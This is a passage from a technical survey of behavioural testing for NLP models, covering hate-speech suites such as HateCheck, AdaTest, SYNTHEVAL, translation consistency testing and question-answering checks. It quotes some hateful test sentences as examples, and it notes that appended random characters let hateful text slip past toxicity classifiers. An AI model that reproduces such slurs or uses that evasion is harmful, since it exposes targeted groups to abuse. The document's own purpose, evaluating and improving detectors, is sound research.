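HateCheck labels its 81 cases of reclaimed slurs as non-hateful. But a platform might reasonably prohibit these slurs for everyone, since a detector given only the text usually can't determine whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets. Under that policy, the expected answer would change, and a model that now passes these cases would fail them.

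| Detector | Pass rate if reclaimed slurs are allowed | Pass rate if all slurs are prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-D | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| BERT-F | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Perspective | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 18.5% | 81.5% |

The detectors' answers are the same in both columns, but their ranking is reversed. Perspective's accuracy on the whole suite would rise only from 76.6% to about 77.5%.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. *Policy Over Purpose* counts about 59% of the 300 posts as reclaimed, based on answers that assume the author belongs to the community. When Chance and colleagues told the same annotators to make no assumption about the author, the annotators called the slur derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. A system that flagged every post would therefore match about 41% of the majority labels from the first question, but 58.5% of the individual answers to the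 second.

Chance and colleagues also asked annotators twice whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that the author didn't. They compared the share of annotators who said yes with Perspective's score for identity attacks. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 when not. Perspective gave each post the same score in both cases because it received only the text.

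## Who writes the tests, and how much can language models help?

A test suite can only reveal weaknesses that its writer thought to look for. CheckList's list of capabilities is meant to help writers think of more of them, and user studies give some idea of how well it works. Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models write test cases and suggest topics, while people check the results.

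### What a list of capabilities adds

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people from industry and universities, all with at least intermediate experience in language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received those descriptions along with the template and word-suggestion tools. They all wrote only minimum functionality tests. Afterwards they rated the failures each test revealed on a scale from 1 (not a bug) through 3 (worth investigating and fixing) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production).

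| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Test cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities. Templates raised the number of cases per test about fortyfold, but the participants who had them found less than one extra serious bug each, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of six. Participants without guidance mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos, while those with the list collectively covered every capability.

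The participants rated their own discoveries, but a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals. A bigger concern is that every test with a high rating counted as a "bug", so someone who wrote three such tests for one weakness would have reported three bugs.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested the service on public datasets and on its own collections for problems such as negation. The team came up with about 30 tests without seeing the researchers' own, and the group had time to implement about 20. Some covered behaviors the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied criticism like "I wish it was good". The team found many previously unknown bugs. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many, and they helped implement the tests, so the session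 doesn't show what the team would have found in five hours without CheckList.

### Five authors, one set of guidelines

Even with the same instructions, people write very different tests. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) gave five people the same written guidelines for testing an in-house detector of offensive content at Microsoft. Each person wrote 18 to 25 templates for content that the detector should flag. The detector missed 38.0%, 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1% of the five people's cases, respectively.

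Failure rates differed even more between authors within a single capability. On negation, the detector missed between 32% and 46% of the first author's cases, depending on the type, but 2.6% of the second author's and 18.3% of the third's. A developer who had hired only the second author would have concluded that the detector handled negation well. Comparing two detectors therefore requires testing both on the same templates, and the failure rate on one author's tests is a poor guide to how well a detector handles a capability in general.

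The work was also slow. Writing five to seven templates took an hour, and a full set took between half a day and two days. The template writers found it hard to start from nothing, and they couldn't tell which templates were useful without seeing the detector's answers. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people would find it easier to check proposed tests than to invent them.

### Generating tests and sorting them by failure

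AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divides the work in this way. It runs in a loop:

1. The tester starts with a few tests on one topic, such as neutral statements about a person's race that a sentiment model should not label negative.
2. The tool puts about seven of these tests into a prompt, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, writes 25 to 150 more in the same style. Tests that the model fails tend to go last in the prompt, where they have more influence on what GPT-3 writes.
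3. The tool runs the new tests on the model and sorts them by how badly it fails, for example by the probability it gives to "negative".
4. The tester reads only the top few, rejects any with a wrong expectation, and saves the rest under the topic or a new subtopic. The saved tests can then go into the next prompt.

The loop can start from tests that the model passes. One person began with "This is not good", which the sentiment model rated positive with probability 0. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28) and "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" (0.60). The search ended at "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with probability 0.94.

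Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an early text generator, in eight-minute tasks. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

In a second study, 24 Americans without technical training, half progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective scored as toxic. They first typed their own statements for five minutes, seeing Perspective's score as they typed, and then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may have helped, since AdaTest always came second, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains a factor of 2.5 at most.

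The participants also wrote statements on behalf of the opposite political side. Six other people judged whether they might appropriately post the statements written for their own side. They approved about half as many statements by writers from the opposite side as by writers from their own. A language model that supplies the wording therefore doesn't replace testers from the groups concerned.

In one case study, a software team building a model to find tasks in emails had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to find and fix bugs. In one hour with AdaTest, two members found many more, including some that the team thought it had fixed. They also found a sentence pattern that nobody had thought to test: "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck." The team had already used GPT-3, so the improvement probably came from AdaTest's loop of running each suggestion on the team's model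 and building on the failures.

### Giving the tester more control

AdaTest gives testers little control over the tests GPT-3 generates. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended AdaTest so that testers could ask for tests in plain language, see all their topics at once and mark an answer as "Not sure".

To decide which prompts to offer testers, Rastogi and colleagues watched six experienced researchers search for failures. The researchers started from known weaknesses, such as sarcasm, then guessed what else might cause failures. After the model labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one researcher guessed that it would fail whenever good news came first. Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five editable prompts. One prompt asks for sentences that fit a given pattern,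 so a tester can check a guess like this on many examples.

Six employees of a technology company then used the new version, AdaTest++, for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service, and three tested a question-answering program built on GPT-3. On average they found about 0.8 failures per minute, compared with 0.6 to 2 in earlier AdaTest sessions. Those sessions had narrower tasks and this study had no control group, so the results don't show whether the additions helped.

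The language model wrote 80% of the failing sentiment tests and nearly two-thirds of the failing questions. The six people created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. More testers would probably have found more topics, so one person with a good tool still covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

Testers each marked an average of 6.3 answers as "Not sure" for the question-answering program, but only 1.6 for the sentiment service. One tester asked what 4 times 8 would be if 2 times 8 were 18 and 3 times 8 were 27. The program answered 32, and the tester couldn't decide whether that was right given the false premise. Some of the recorded failures are also debatable, such as the program's answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which is an opinion rather than an error.

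### Finding out what to test

AdaTest builds on failures it has already found, so its users tend to keep testing close to them. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Weaver, a tool that suggests topics instead of sentences. The tester enters a subject such as "online toxicity", and Weaver asks a language model 25 standard questions about it, such as what types exist and how people carry it out. Weaver then asks the same questions about the answers, which produces a tree of topics.

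The tree is too large to read in full, so Weaver first shows ten topics that are relevant but different from one another. It looks for the set S that maximizes

Σ d(i, j) + α Σ r(i)

The first sum covers all pairs of topics in S, where d(i, j) is the distance in meaning between topics i and j, as measured by another language model. The second sum covers the individual topics, where r(i) is topic i's relevance to the subject and α sets how much relevance counts. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so Weaver repeatedly removes the topic that contributes least until ten remain.

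Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for or against something. The subjects were feminism and action on climate change. Each student used Weaver for one subject but not the other, and had AdaTest's suggestions for both. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more topics, which fell into 47.7% more distinct clusters, but they found about 11 failures with or without it. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions students without Weaver would run out of topics and find fewer failures, which is plausible but untested.

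Weaver also influenced which topics the students chose. When testing views on feminism, students who used it looked at violence much more often than those who didn't, but rarely at science and engineering careers, which students without it often chose. Suggestions can widen each person's search while making different people's searches more alike. To guard against this, testers can write down their own topics before they see any suggestions.

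Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, searched for weaknesses by looking for disagreement between two models. They had Llama 2, an open language model, write 100,000 sentences, each starting from five words taken from a real text. Both Llama 2 and the classifier under test then labeled every sentence. For each sentence, let c be the classifier's most likely label. The size of the disagreement is

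|p<sub>classifier</sub>(c) − p<sub>Llama</sub>(c)|

where p is the probability that each model gives to c. People read through the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreement, looked for recurring patterns and turned them into templates, 12 for sentiment and 8 for toxicity.

One of these patterns is "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A RoBERTa model with 92.4% accuracy on held-out movie reviews labeled only 10.2% of such sentences correctly. It mislabeled every sentence like "This book is a perfect little atrocity." The people reading the sentences also noticed that classifiers often misread irony, but they couldn't write a template for it, so irony is not in the finished tests.

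Another pattern came from a flaw in the generator, Llama 2, which sometimes ended a sentence with random characters. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested two toxicity classifiers on hateful sentences with 60 to 70 random characters added. Both were right less than 6% of the time. With only ten random characters, one got 83.7% right and the other 100%. The low scores show a real weakness, but few people would write such text except to evade a filter.

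### Are generated cases better than hand-written ones?

The most direct comparison comes from hate speech detection, where *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, leaving out the spelling variations. A second model then checked each case against simple statements. A case of negated hate passed only if the model found a negation in the text and then, after a program removed the negating words, found hate speech in what remained. "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" failed because it contains no negation. The filter removed about a fifth of the 5,874 cases, leaving 4,731.

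The generated cases were more varied than HateCheck's. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap in four-word sequences was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for HateCheck. They also included prejudices specific to a group, whereas a HateCheck template repeats the same insult for all seven groups.

Jin and colleagues also call the generated cases more natural because GPT-2 predicted them better. This is weak evidence, since one language model is likely to predict another's text well. Real posts are often hard to predict because they contain slang, typos and broken grammar.

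They then ran both suites on HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. The table gives the number of functionalities on which HateBERT was less accurate with one suite than with the other.

| HateBERT's accuracy | Hateful functionalities | Non-hateful functionalities |
|---|---|---|
| Lower on generated cases | 10 | 3 |
| Lower on HateCheck's cases | 1 | 7 |
| Within three points | 2 | 1 |

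The generated hate was harder to detect because it often contained no slurs or profanity, as in "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?" But the generated harmless cases were mostly easier than those in HateCheck. Testers who replaced the hand-written suite with the generated one would find more missed hate but could overlook many false flags, so using both makes more sense.

### Wrong labels

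Crowd workers rated a sample of the generated messages. Their verdict matched the intended label for 91.5% of messages before filtering and 92.7% of those that passed the filter, so the filter hardly improved the labels. It was better at removing messages that didn't test the intended functionality. One trained expert judged that 83.3% of messages tested it before filtering and 88.6% did afterward. The crowd workers' judgments on this point were of little use, because the workers agreed with each other barely more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.05).

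Some remaining errors are easy to see. One case labeled non-hateful reads "All heterosexuals should be eradicated from society." GPT-3.5 wrote it as abuse of an unprotected group, but HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation. Another case, "I love being a proud trans individual!", is supposed to contain a reclaimed slur but contains none. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 struggled with reclaimed slurs and with harmless words that resemble slurs, and that people may have to write these cases. Reclaimed slurs are also among the cases that detectors get wrong most often, so a fully generated suite would be weak on some of the cases that most need good tests.

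A small share of wrong labels can produce a large share of the reported failures. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 generated cases have the wrong label, close to the rate in GPT-HateCheck, and that a detector misjudges 5% of all texts. It fails about 47 of the 930 correctly labeled cases. It also appears to fail about 67 of the 70 mislabeled cases, because its correct answers don't match the labels. Nearly 60% of the reported failures are then false alarms, and the proportion would be higher for a more accurate detector.

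*AEON* (2022) proposes automatically scoring the quality of generated cases to reduce such false alarms, but a person still has to read the failures. In AdaTest, that person rejects suggestions such as "I'm tired of being silenced", which GPT-3 proposed as a sentence that should not count as negative. Reading only the failures takes much less time than reading the whole suite, and it catches most of the wrong labels that matter.

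### Choosing the cases that a model fails

Searching for failures is a good way to find bugs, but it can make them look more common than they are. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 valid tests and the model being tested fails four of them. The tool puts these four at the top of the list, and the tester saves the first eight. The model fails 50% of the saved tests but only 4% of all the tests GPT-3 wrote.

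In Ribeiro and Lundberg's expert study, participants found many failures of Microsoft's sentiment service on negated positive statements. For example, the service labeled "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. The same service had a 0% failure rate on this topic in the original CheckList tests. The CheckList templates missed real weaknesses, but the failures participants found don't show how often customers would encounter such errors.

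Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. If two models each fail 10% of cases independently, and a tester keeps only the cases that the first one fails, the first fails 100% of the remaining cases and the second still fails 10%. Ribeiro and Lundberg saw a milder version of this when they took tests collected on Microsoft's service and ran them on Google's. They found failures immediately in most topics, but found none in immigration until they ran a single round of new suggestions. Without that round, Google's service would have looked better on immigration only because nobody had searched for its mistakes.

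Searching for disagreement has a different bias, because it misses mistakes that the two models share. If Llama 2 and the classifier are both confident in the same wrong answer, their disagreement is close to zero and no person reviews the sentence. Llama 2's accuracy on the movie reviews was 93.0%, barely above the classifier's 92.4%, so its answers can't be treated as ground truth either.

The generators in these studies date from 2020 to 2023. Current models would probably make fewer labeling mistakes, but they would not remove the selection effect. To estimate a failure rate, a tester can use the search to find a weakness, then write or generate new cases of the same kind and keep every valid one, whether or not the model fails it. The templates in *SYNTHEVAL* partly do this, since each produces sentences that nobody selected individually. But people chose the templates because a classifier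 seemed to fail on them, so an average over the 12 sentiment templates would still exaggerate how often the classifier is wrong.

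## How can translation and open-ended answers be tested?

A program can easily check whether two outputs from a classifier match, because each is one label from a short list. But most sentences have several good translations. For example, a translation of "On Friday, we went to the movies" can often put the day first or last. Answers to open-ended questions vary even more. A tester therefore needs a comparison rule for deciding when two different texts count as equivalent, or when one text counts as correct.

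### Comparison rules and their errors

The table lists five common rules, each with a good output that it can reject and a bad one that it can accept.

| The output passes if | Good output it can reject | Bad output it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| The texts match exactly | "After 10 years" instead of "10 years from now" | The same mistake in both texts |
| The sentences have the same grammatical structure | The same two phrases, because their structures differ | "3 kilometers" for "3 miles" |
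| A similarity score is above a threshold | A Chinese phrase for "not yet" that shares no characters with the other text's phrase | One extra Chinese character that means "but" |
| It contains an accepted translation of one fragment | A correct translation that is missing from the list | The right unit in an otherwise wrong sentence |
| A language model judges that the texts agree | A correct answer in unexpected wording | A fluent answer with the wrong year |

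Many of the metamorphic relations that Cho and colleagues cataloged require only "equivalence" between outputs, so the tester still has to choose one of these rules.

Exact match works best for short answers, but even then it causes some false alarms. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) examined false alarms in reading comprehension tests and found that 9% occurred because a correct answer was missing from the accepted list. Another 55% occurred because the edit had changed the right answer, which no comparison rule can fix.

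### Does the translation keep its structure?

He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, start from the assumption that similar sentences should have translations with similar grammar. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace one noun or adjective in a sentence with another that BERT suggests for that position, such as "tall" for "smart".
2. Translate the original and the edited sentences.
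3. Run a parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations such as subject and object, on each translation. Count how often each type of relation occurs.
4. Add up the differences between the two sets of counts. If the total exceeds a threshold, report the pair.

In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and it was also correct when "cute" replaced "smart". With "tall", the translation meant "I live on campus, I am tall." This error changed the sentence's structure as well as its meaning.

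Comparing counts of relations has an advantage over comparing characters, because moving "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end reorders many characters but leaves the relations the same.

Pinjia He and colleagues tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator on English-to-Chinese translation, using 200 sentences from CNN articles. They compared the translations' structure in three ways and read every report of a suspected error. The table shows how many reports contained a real translation error. The totals are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

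| What the program compares | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 55 of 100 | 60 of 102 |
| Types of phrase | 62 of 101 | 67 of 100 |
| Grammatical relations | 64 of 92 | 70 of 100 |

In one error, Bing left "to Congress" out of its translation of "pleaded guilty to lying to Congress". This changed the legal meaning, because lying to Congress is a crime and ordinary lying usually isn't.

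Raising the threshold produces fewer reports, but a larger share of them are right. About 70% of the Bing reports were right with a threshold of 4, and about 86% with a threshold of 15.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because He and colleagues counted a report as right if either translation contained an error, even one already present in the translation of the original sentence. Google's translations of the original sentences in the reports contained 55 errors, and the top-ranked edited sentences revealed another 45. Since errors were so common, some randomly chosen pairs would also have counted as successes. The study doesn't report how many, so it doesn't show how much the structural comparison adds.

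The false alarms had three main causes. BERT sometimes suggested a word that made no sense, as when "on the way" became "on the fact". The parser sometimes made mistakes, and some sentences had two correct translations with different structures.

### TransRepair, from edit to verdict

*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents TransRepair, a tool that compares the wording of translations instead of their grammar. It also swaps one word in the source sentence, then checks that the rest of the translation stays nearly the same.

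In one of their examples, from July 2019, Google Translate translated "good" in "Men do good research in computer science" as the Chinese for "very good". When "women" replaced "men", it translated "good" as the Chinese for "a lot of".

The tool needs to ignore the swapped word, but it can't be sure which Chinese characters translate it. It therefore finds the stretches where the two translations differ, deletes them one at a time, and keeps the highest similarity score it can get. One of its four similarity measures is

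similarity = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer text.

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Here is how that measure works on the example:

- The two translations have 17 and 16 characters. They differ in the words for "men" and "women" and in the words for "very good" and "a lot".
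- Deleting the characters for "men" and "women" leaves 15 and 14 characters.
- The remaining texts share 13 characters in the same order, so the similarity is 13/15, or 0.87. No other deletion gives a higher score.
- The threshold is 0.963, so the tool reports an inconsistency.

The report is correct, because "a lot of research" is a mistranslation of "good research". But if Google had made the same mistake for men, the two texts would have been identical after the deletion, with a similarity of 1, and both wrong translations would have passed.

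Sun and colleagues chose the threshold by labeling 100 Google translations by hand and finding the value that best matched their labels. They then tested it on 298 more translations, 107 (36%) of which they judged inconsistent with the translation of the original sentence. The rule flagged 113, including 91 of those 107, so 81% of its flags were correct and it found 85% of the inconsistencies.

The paper also gives a precision of 99% for the edited sentences, which is not the share of reports that are right. In a sample of 400 edited sentences, 397 were grammatical and should have had a translation consistent with the original. One exception changed "a kind spirit" to "a sort spirit". Sun and colleagues achieved this precision by filtering out all but 4,692 of 21,960 edited sentences.

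TransRepair can also repair a flagged translation by using the translation of a similar sentence and putting the original word back in. Sun and colleagues compared 39 pairs of Google translations before and after repair.

| After repair | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the pair | 33 | 4 | 2 |
| Quality of each translation | 22 | 48 | 8 |

Most pairs became more consistent, but most individual translations did not improve. Consistency is useful for finding suspicious translations, but it is a poor measure of translation quality.

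A tester who has human translations of both the original and the edited sentence can measure quality directly. *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) scores each output against its human reference. A system passes if both scores are high and differ by less than a set amount. This method catches a mistake that occurs in both translations, but it needs a human reference for every edited sentence.

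### Checking only the part that matters

In *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023) use minimum functionality tests that check one fragment of each output rather than comparing whole sentences. They consider invariance and directional tests less suitable for translation because a sentence has many correct translations.

To test physical units, for example, they ask ChatGPT for varied English sentences that each contain one unit, such as "I ran 3 miles." They then ask it for every valid German translation of "miles", and it returns "Meilen" and "mi". A translator passes with "Ich lief 3 Meilen" and fails with "Ich lief 3 km", which changes the distance. The test ignores other mistakes in the sentence.

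Ferrando and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences from ChatGPT for each of nine properties, including numbers, units, currencies, web addresses and idioms. ChatGPT often repeated itself, and only 5.2% of the currency sentences introduced a new currency. They therefore calculated a pass rate for each distinct value and averaged those rates, so that a few common currencies would not dominate a translator's result.

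They tested six open models and an unnamed commercial system on translation from English into German, and most of these also on Spanish and Japanese. The commercial system was the most consistent across properties, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones. But some results differed sharply from the usual quality scores. The next table covers translation into German. COMET is a standard measure of overall quality, where higher scores are better, and the last column shows which model translated whole numbers more reliably.

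| Models compared | COMET scores | Better on whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, small and large | 85.9 and 88.0 | Small |
| WMT21 and the commercial system | 88.8 and 89.3 | WMT21 |
| M2M small and NLLB large | 79.5 and 88.0 | No clear difference |

Replacing the small NLLB model with the large one would have improved translations overall but made the translation of numbers less reliable, and a developer who checked only COMET scores would have missed the decline.

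In the tests, the two models trained for a single language pair also sometimes translated parts of web addresses. One example was turning "www.scientificjournal.org" into "www.cientificojournal.org", which leads to a different site or to none. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that models trained to produce only Spanish have trouble leaving English text unchanged.

Other failures depend on the tester's preferences. The commercial system did poorly on whole numbers in Spanish because it wrote "12,577" with a comma. Some Spanish-speaking countries write numbers this way and others don't, so a tester has to decide which readers the translation is for.

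To check the verdicts, Ferrando and colleagues read 100 passes and 100 failures for each property in Spanish. For units, large numbers and currencies, many of the failures were actually correct translations that were missing from ChatGPT's list. After they corrected the lists, few errors remained in a new sample. Pass rates rose for all the systems, so their ranking stayed about the same.

Short entries in the lists could cause the opposite error. According to the paper, an accepted translation can match any part of the output, regardless of capitalization. If this is literally true, "mi" would also match the German word "mit" ("with"), and a translation that wrongly changed miles to kilometers would pass if it contained "mit". Matching whole words would prevent this.

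Idioms need a different rule because nobody can list every good translation. For each idiom, ChatGPT writes one translation of its meaning and one literal translation. For "over the moon" in Spanish, these are "muy emocionado" (very excited) and "sobre la luna". A model that measures similarity of meaning then compares the output with both. The output passes if its closest phrase is at least as similar to the translation of the meaning as to the literal one.

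This rule was unreliable. In German, 59 of 100 passes and 16 of 100 failures were wrong. In Spanish, 50 and 11 were. At the German error rates, a system with a reported pass rate of 40% would have translated only about 26% of the idioms correctly (0.40 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 0.16). Ferrando and colleagues find that all the systems are weak on idioms. This is probably true, since correcting the errors would lower the scores, but the scores are too inaccurate for close comparisons between systems.

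### Asking recursively

For question answering, a tester can turn an answer into a new question and check whether the two answers are consistent. *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (Chen, Jin and Xie, 2021) introduces QAAskeR, a tool that does this without labeled answers. It combines a question and its answer into a statement, generates a follow-up question from the statement, and gives that question to the same system.

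It has three rules. In these invented examples, the statement is "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911."

| Rule | First question and answer | Follow-up question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question to open question | "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" Marie Curie | "What did Marie Curie win in 1911?" | The Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| Open question to yes/no question | "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" Marie Curie | "Did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" | Yes |
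| Yes/no question to open question | "Did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" Yes | "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" | Marie Curie |

Originally, when the first answer was "No", the third rule made the tool ask about a negative statement. A question like "Who did not win the prize?" has millions of correct answers. *Artifact for the Paper "Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively"* explains that the developers changed the rule in February 2023. The tool now asks the positive question and checks that the rejected answer does not appear.

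Zhu (2022) describes the comparison rule in seminar slides on the paper. The tool drops minor words such as "the" and "of". For each remaining word in the expected answer, it finds the most similar word in the system's answer, using numerical representations of word meaning. It then averages these similarities and reports a violation if the average is below 0.6. "The president of Egypt" and "Egyptian president" score (1.00 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.87, so they count as the same answer.

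The threshold is low for short answers. If the system output "the president of France" instead, "president" would again score 1, and the average would reach 0.6 if "France" and "Egypt" had a similarity of at least 0.2. They probably do, since both are countries, so the tool would miss the error.

Chen, Jin and Xie tested UnifiedQA, a research model that handles several types of question. They report violations at "over 80% of valid cases". According to Zhu's slides, 80% is the share of reported violations that two inspectors found valid, not UnifiedQA's failure rate. A violation was valid if at least one of the two answers was wrong. Switching between open and yes/no questions revealed more violations than asking another open question. In a small manual trial on Google Search, 5 of 20 cases produced a violation.

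A system can also pass by being consistently wrong. Suppose it answers the first question with "Pierre Curie". The tool follows up with "Did Pierre Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911?" and the system answers "Yes". The two answers agree, so the system passes, even though Pierre Curie died in 1906.

It is harder for wrong answers to agree with each other when a test compares more of them. *Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) checks whether a system's answers to several questions are logically consistent. For example, a system that says Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carla's father should also say that Ann is Carla's grandmother. False answers would still pass this test if they were consistent with each other.

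Researchers have also used consistency to look for hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) assumes that a hallucinated answer will violate metamorphic relations. On Mistral-7B, its method had an average F1 score of 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, an earlier detector. The maximum score is 1, so even the better method made many mistakes. Consistency checks may miss a falsehood that the model has learned, because the model may repeat it in every answer.

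### Language models as the comparison rule

Starting from a known answer can catch consistent mistakes. In *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a word or phrase from a passage and have GPT-4o-mini write a question whose answer is that word or phrase. They then ask the same model each question five times and keep the question only if the most common reply matches the intended answer. This filtering raised the share of correct questions from 82% to 97% for questions about things or actions in the passage, and from 33% to 96% for questions about how two things are related.

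The CQ2A tool first computes a similarity score between the tested system's answer and the intended one. If the score is too low, GPT-4o-mini reads the passage and judges whether the two answers agree. CQ2A reports a bug only if the answers fail both checks.

Liu and colleagues tested a later version of UnifiedQA on three datasets. They compared CQ2A with QAQA, which adds material to existing questions, and with QAAskeR+, an extended QAAskeR. The table shows the percentage of reported bugs that were real, based on 100 reports per cell.

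| Dataset | CQ2A, things and actions | CQ2A, relations | QAQA | QAAskeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 94 | 86 | 62 | 34 |
| SQuAD2 (Wikipedia passages) | 81 | 74 | 23 | 73 |
| NarrativeQA (books and films) | 82 | 82 | 29 | 74 |

The table partly measures how well each tool writes questions, so CQ2A's advantage doesn't come only from its comparison rule. Liu and colleagues also counted a report as false if the question was unnatural or unrelated to the passage, even when the system had answered it wrongly, and the older tools often write such questions. This standard makes sense for a developer who cares about real users.

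Requiring two failed checks reduces false alarms but can miss errors. If an answer with the wrong year is similar enough to pass the first check, the language model never evaluates it. Liu and colleagues inspected only the reported bugs, so their study doesn't show how many errors CQ2A missed.

Language models can also be poor judges. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) had models look for defects in 75 faulty database queries and 15 correct ones. The last column applies the results to a hypothetical test of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

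| Model | Faulty queries detected | Correct queries flagged | False alarms among reports in the imaginary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 68% | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 33% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, through its own service | 89% | 0% | 0% |

With only 15 correct queries, the differences in the second column of figures could be due to chance. Checking a database query also differs from comparing two answers, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025. But any judge can produce many false alarms when most outputs are right.

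A tester can test the judge before relying on it, as Ludwick and Hsiao do with directional tests of scoring models. For a judge that compares answers, a few simple tests cover the most obvious mistakes. The judge should accept two identical answers, give the same verdict when the tester swaps the order of two answers, and reject an answer after the tester changes a date or adds "not".

Choosing questions carefully also makes the judge's task easier. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) has a language model write tests for systems that answer from a collection of documents. One of its question types, "negative rejection", asks for something the documents don't contain. The right response is to say that the documents don't contain the answer, which is much easier to recognize than a correct summary of a long report.

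## What happens when a model is trained on the tests?

When a test suite exposes a weakness, developers can train the model on more examples of the same kind. If a sentiment classifier fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", a developer can generate a few thousand similar sentences, label them and continue training. The pass rate will almost certainly rise, but the model may only have learned to reverse its answer whenever a sentence ends in "but it wasn't". That shortcut would produce the same pass rate as learning how negation works.

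A test suite helps improve a model only if developers act on the failures, but if they train on similar cases, a high pass rate may no longer show that the model has the skill. Ribeiro and Lundberg used further training to fix the bugs they found with AdaTest and report that this added no new bugs, but studies of published suites have had more mixed results.

### Leaving part of the suite out

The simplest precaution is to split the test cases at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches a model that has memorized individual sentences, but not one that has learned the templates, because both parts contain sentences from the same templates. *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* (2022) corrects a model with ten examples of a phenomenon and measures success on other examples of that phenomenon, so its scores have the same limitation.

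A stricter check leaves whole groups of cases out of training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, applied it to HateCheck's 29 functionalities, which fall into 11 classes such as negation, slurs and counter-speech. They left out one functionality, one class or one of the seven target groups at a time, and trained a new model for each split.

Leaving out a single functionality still leaves closely related cases in the training data. For example, a model trained without "{GROUP} lives do not matter" may still train on "No {GROUP} deserves to die", which also involves negation. Leaving out the whole class of functionalities removes both.

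### Training on HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth took BERT models already trained on one of the two tweet datasets Röttger and colleagues had used, and trained them further on HateCheck. As expected, the models did far better on new cases of functionalities they had seen. They also improved on functionalities and target groups left out of training. The gain was larger for target groups, probably because the same templates cover all seven groups and only the name is new. Accuracy fell slightly on classes left out of training, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

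The models became significantly worse on ordinary tweets. Luz de Araujo and Roth also trained a BERT model on HateCheck alone. It did about as well as the others on HateCheck but much worse on tweets, so a model can do very well on the suite and still be a poor hate speech detector.

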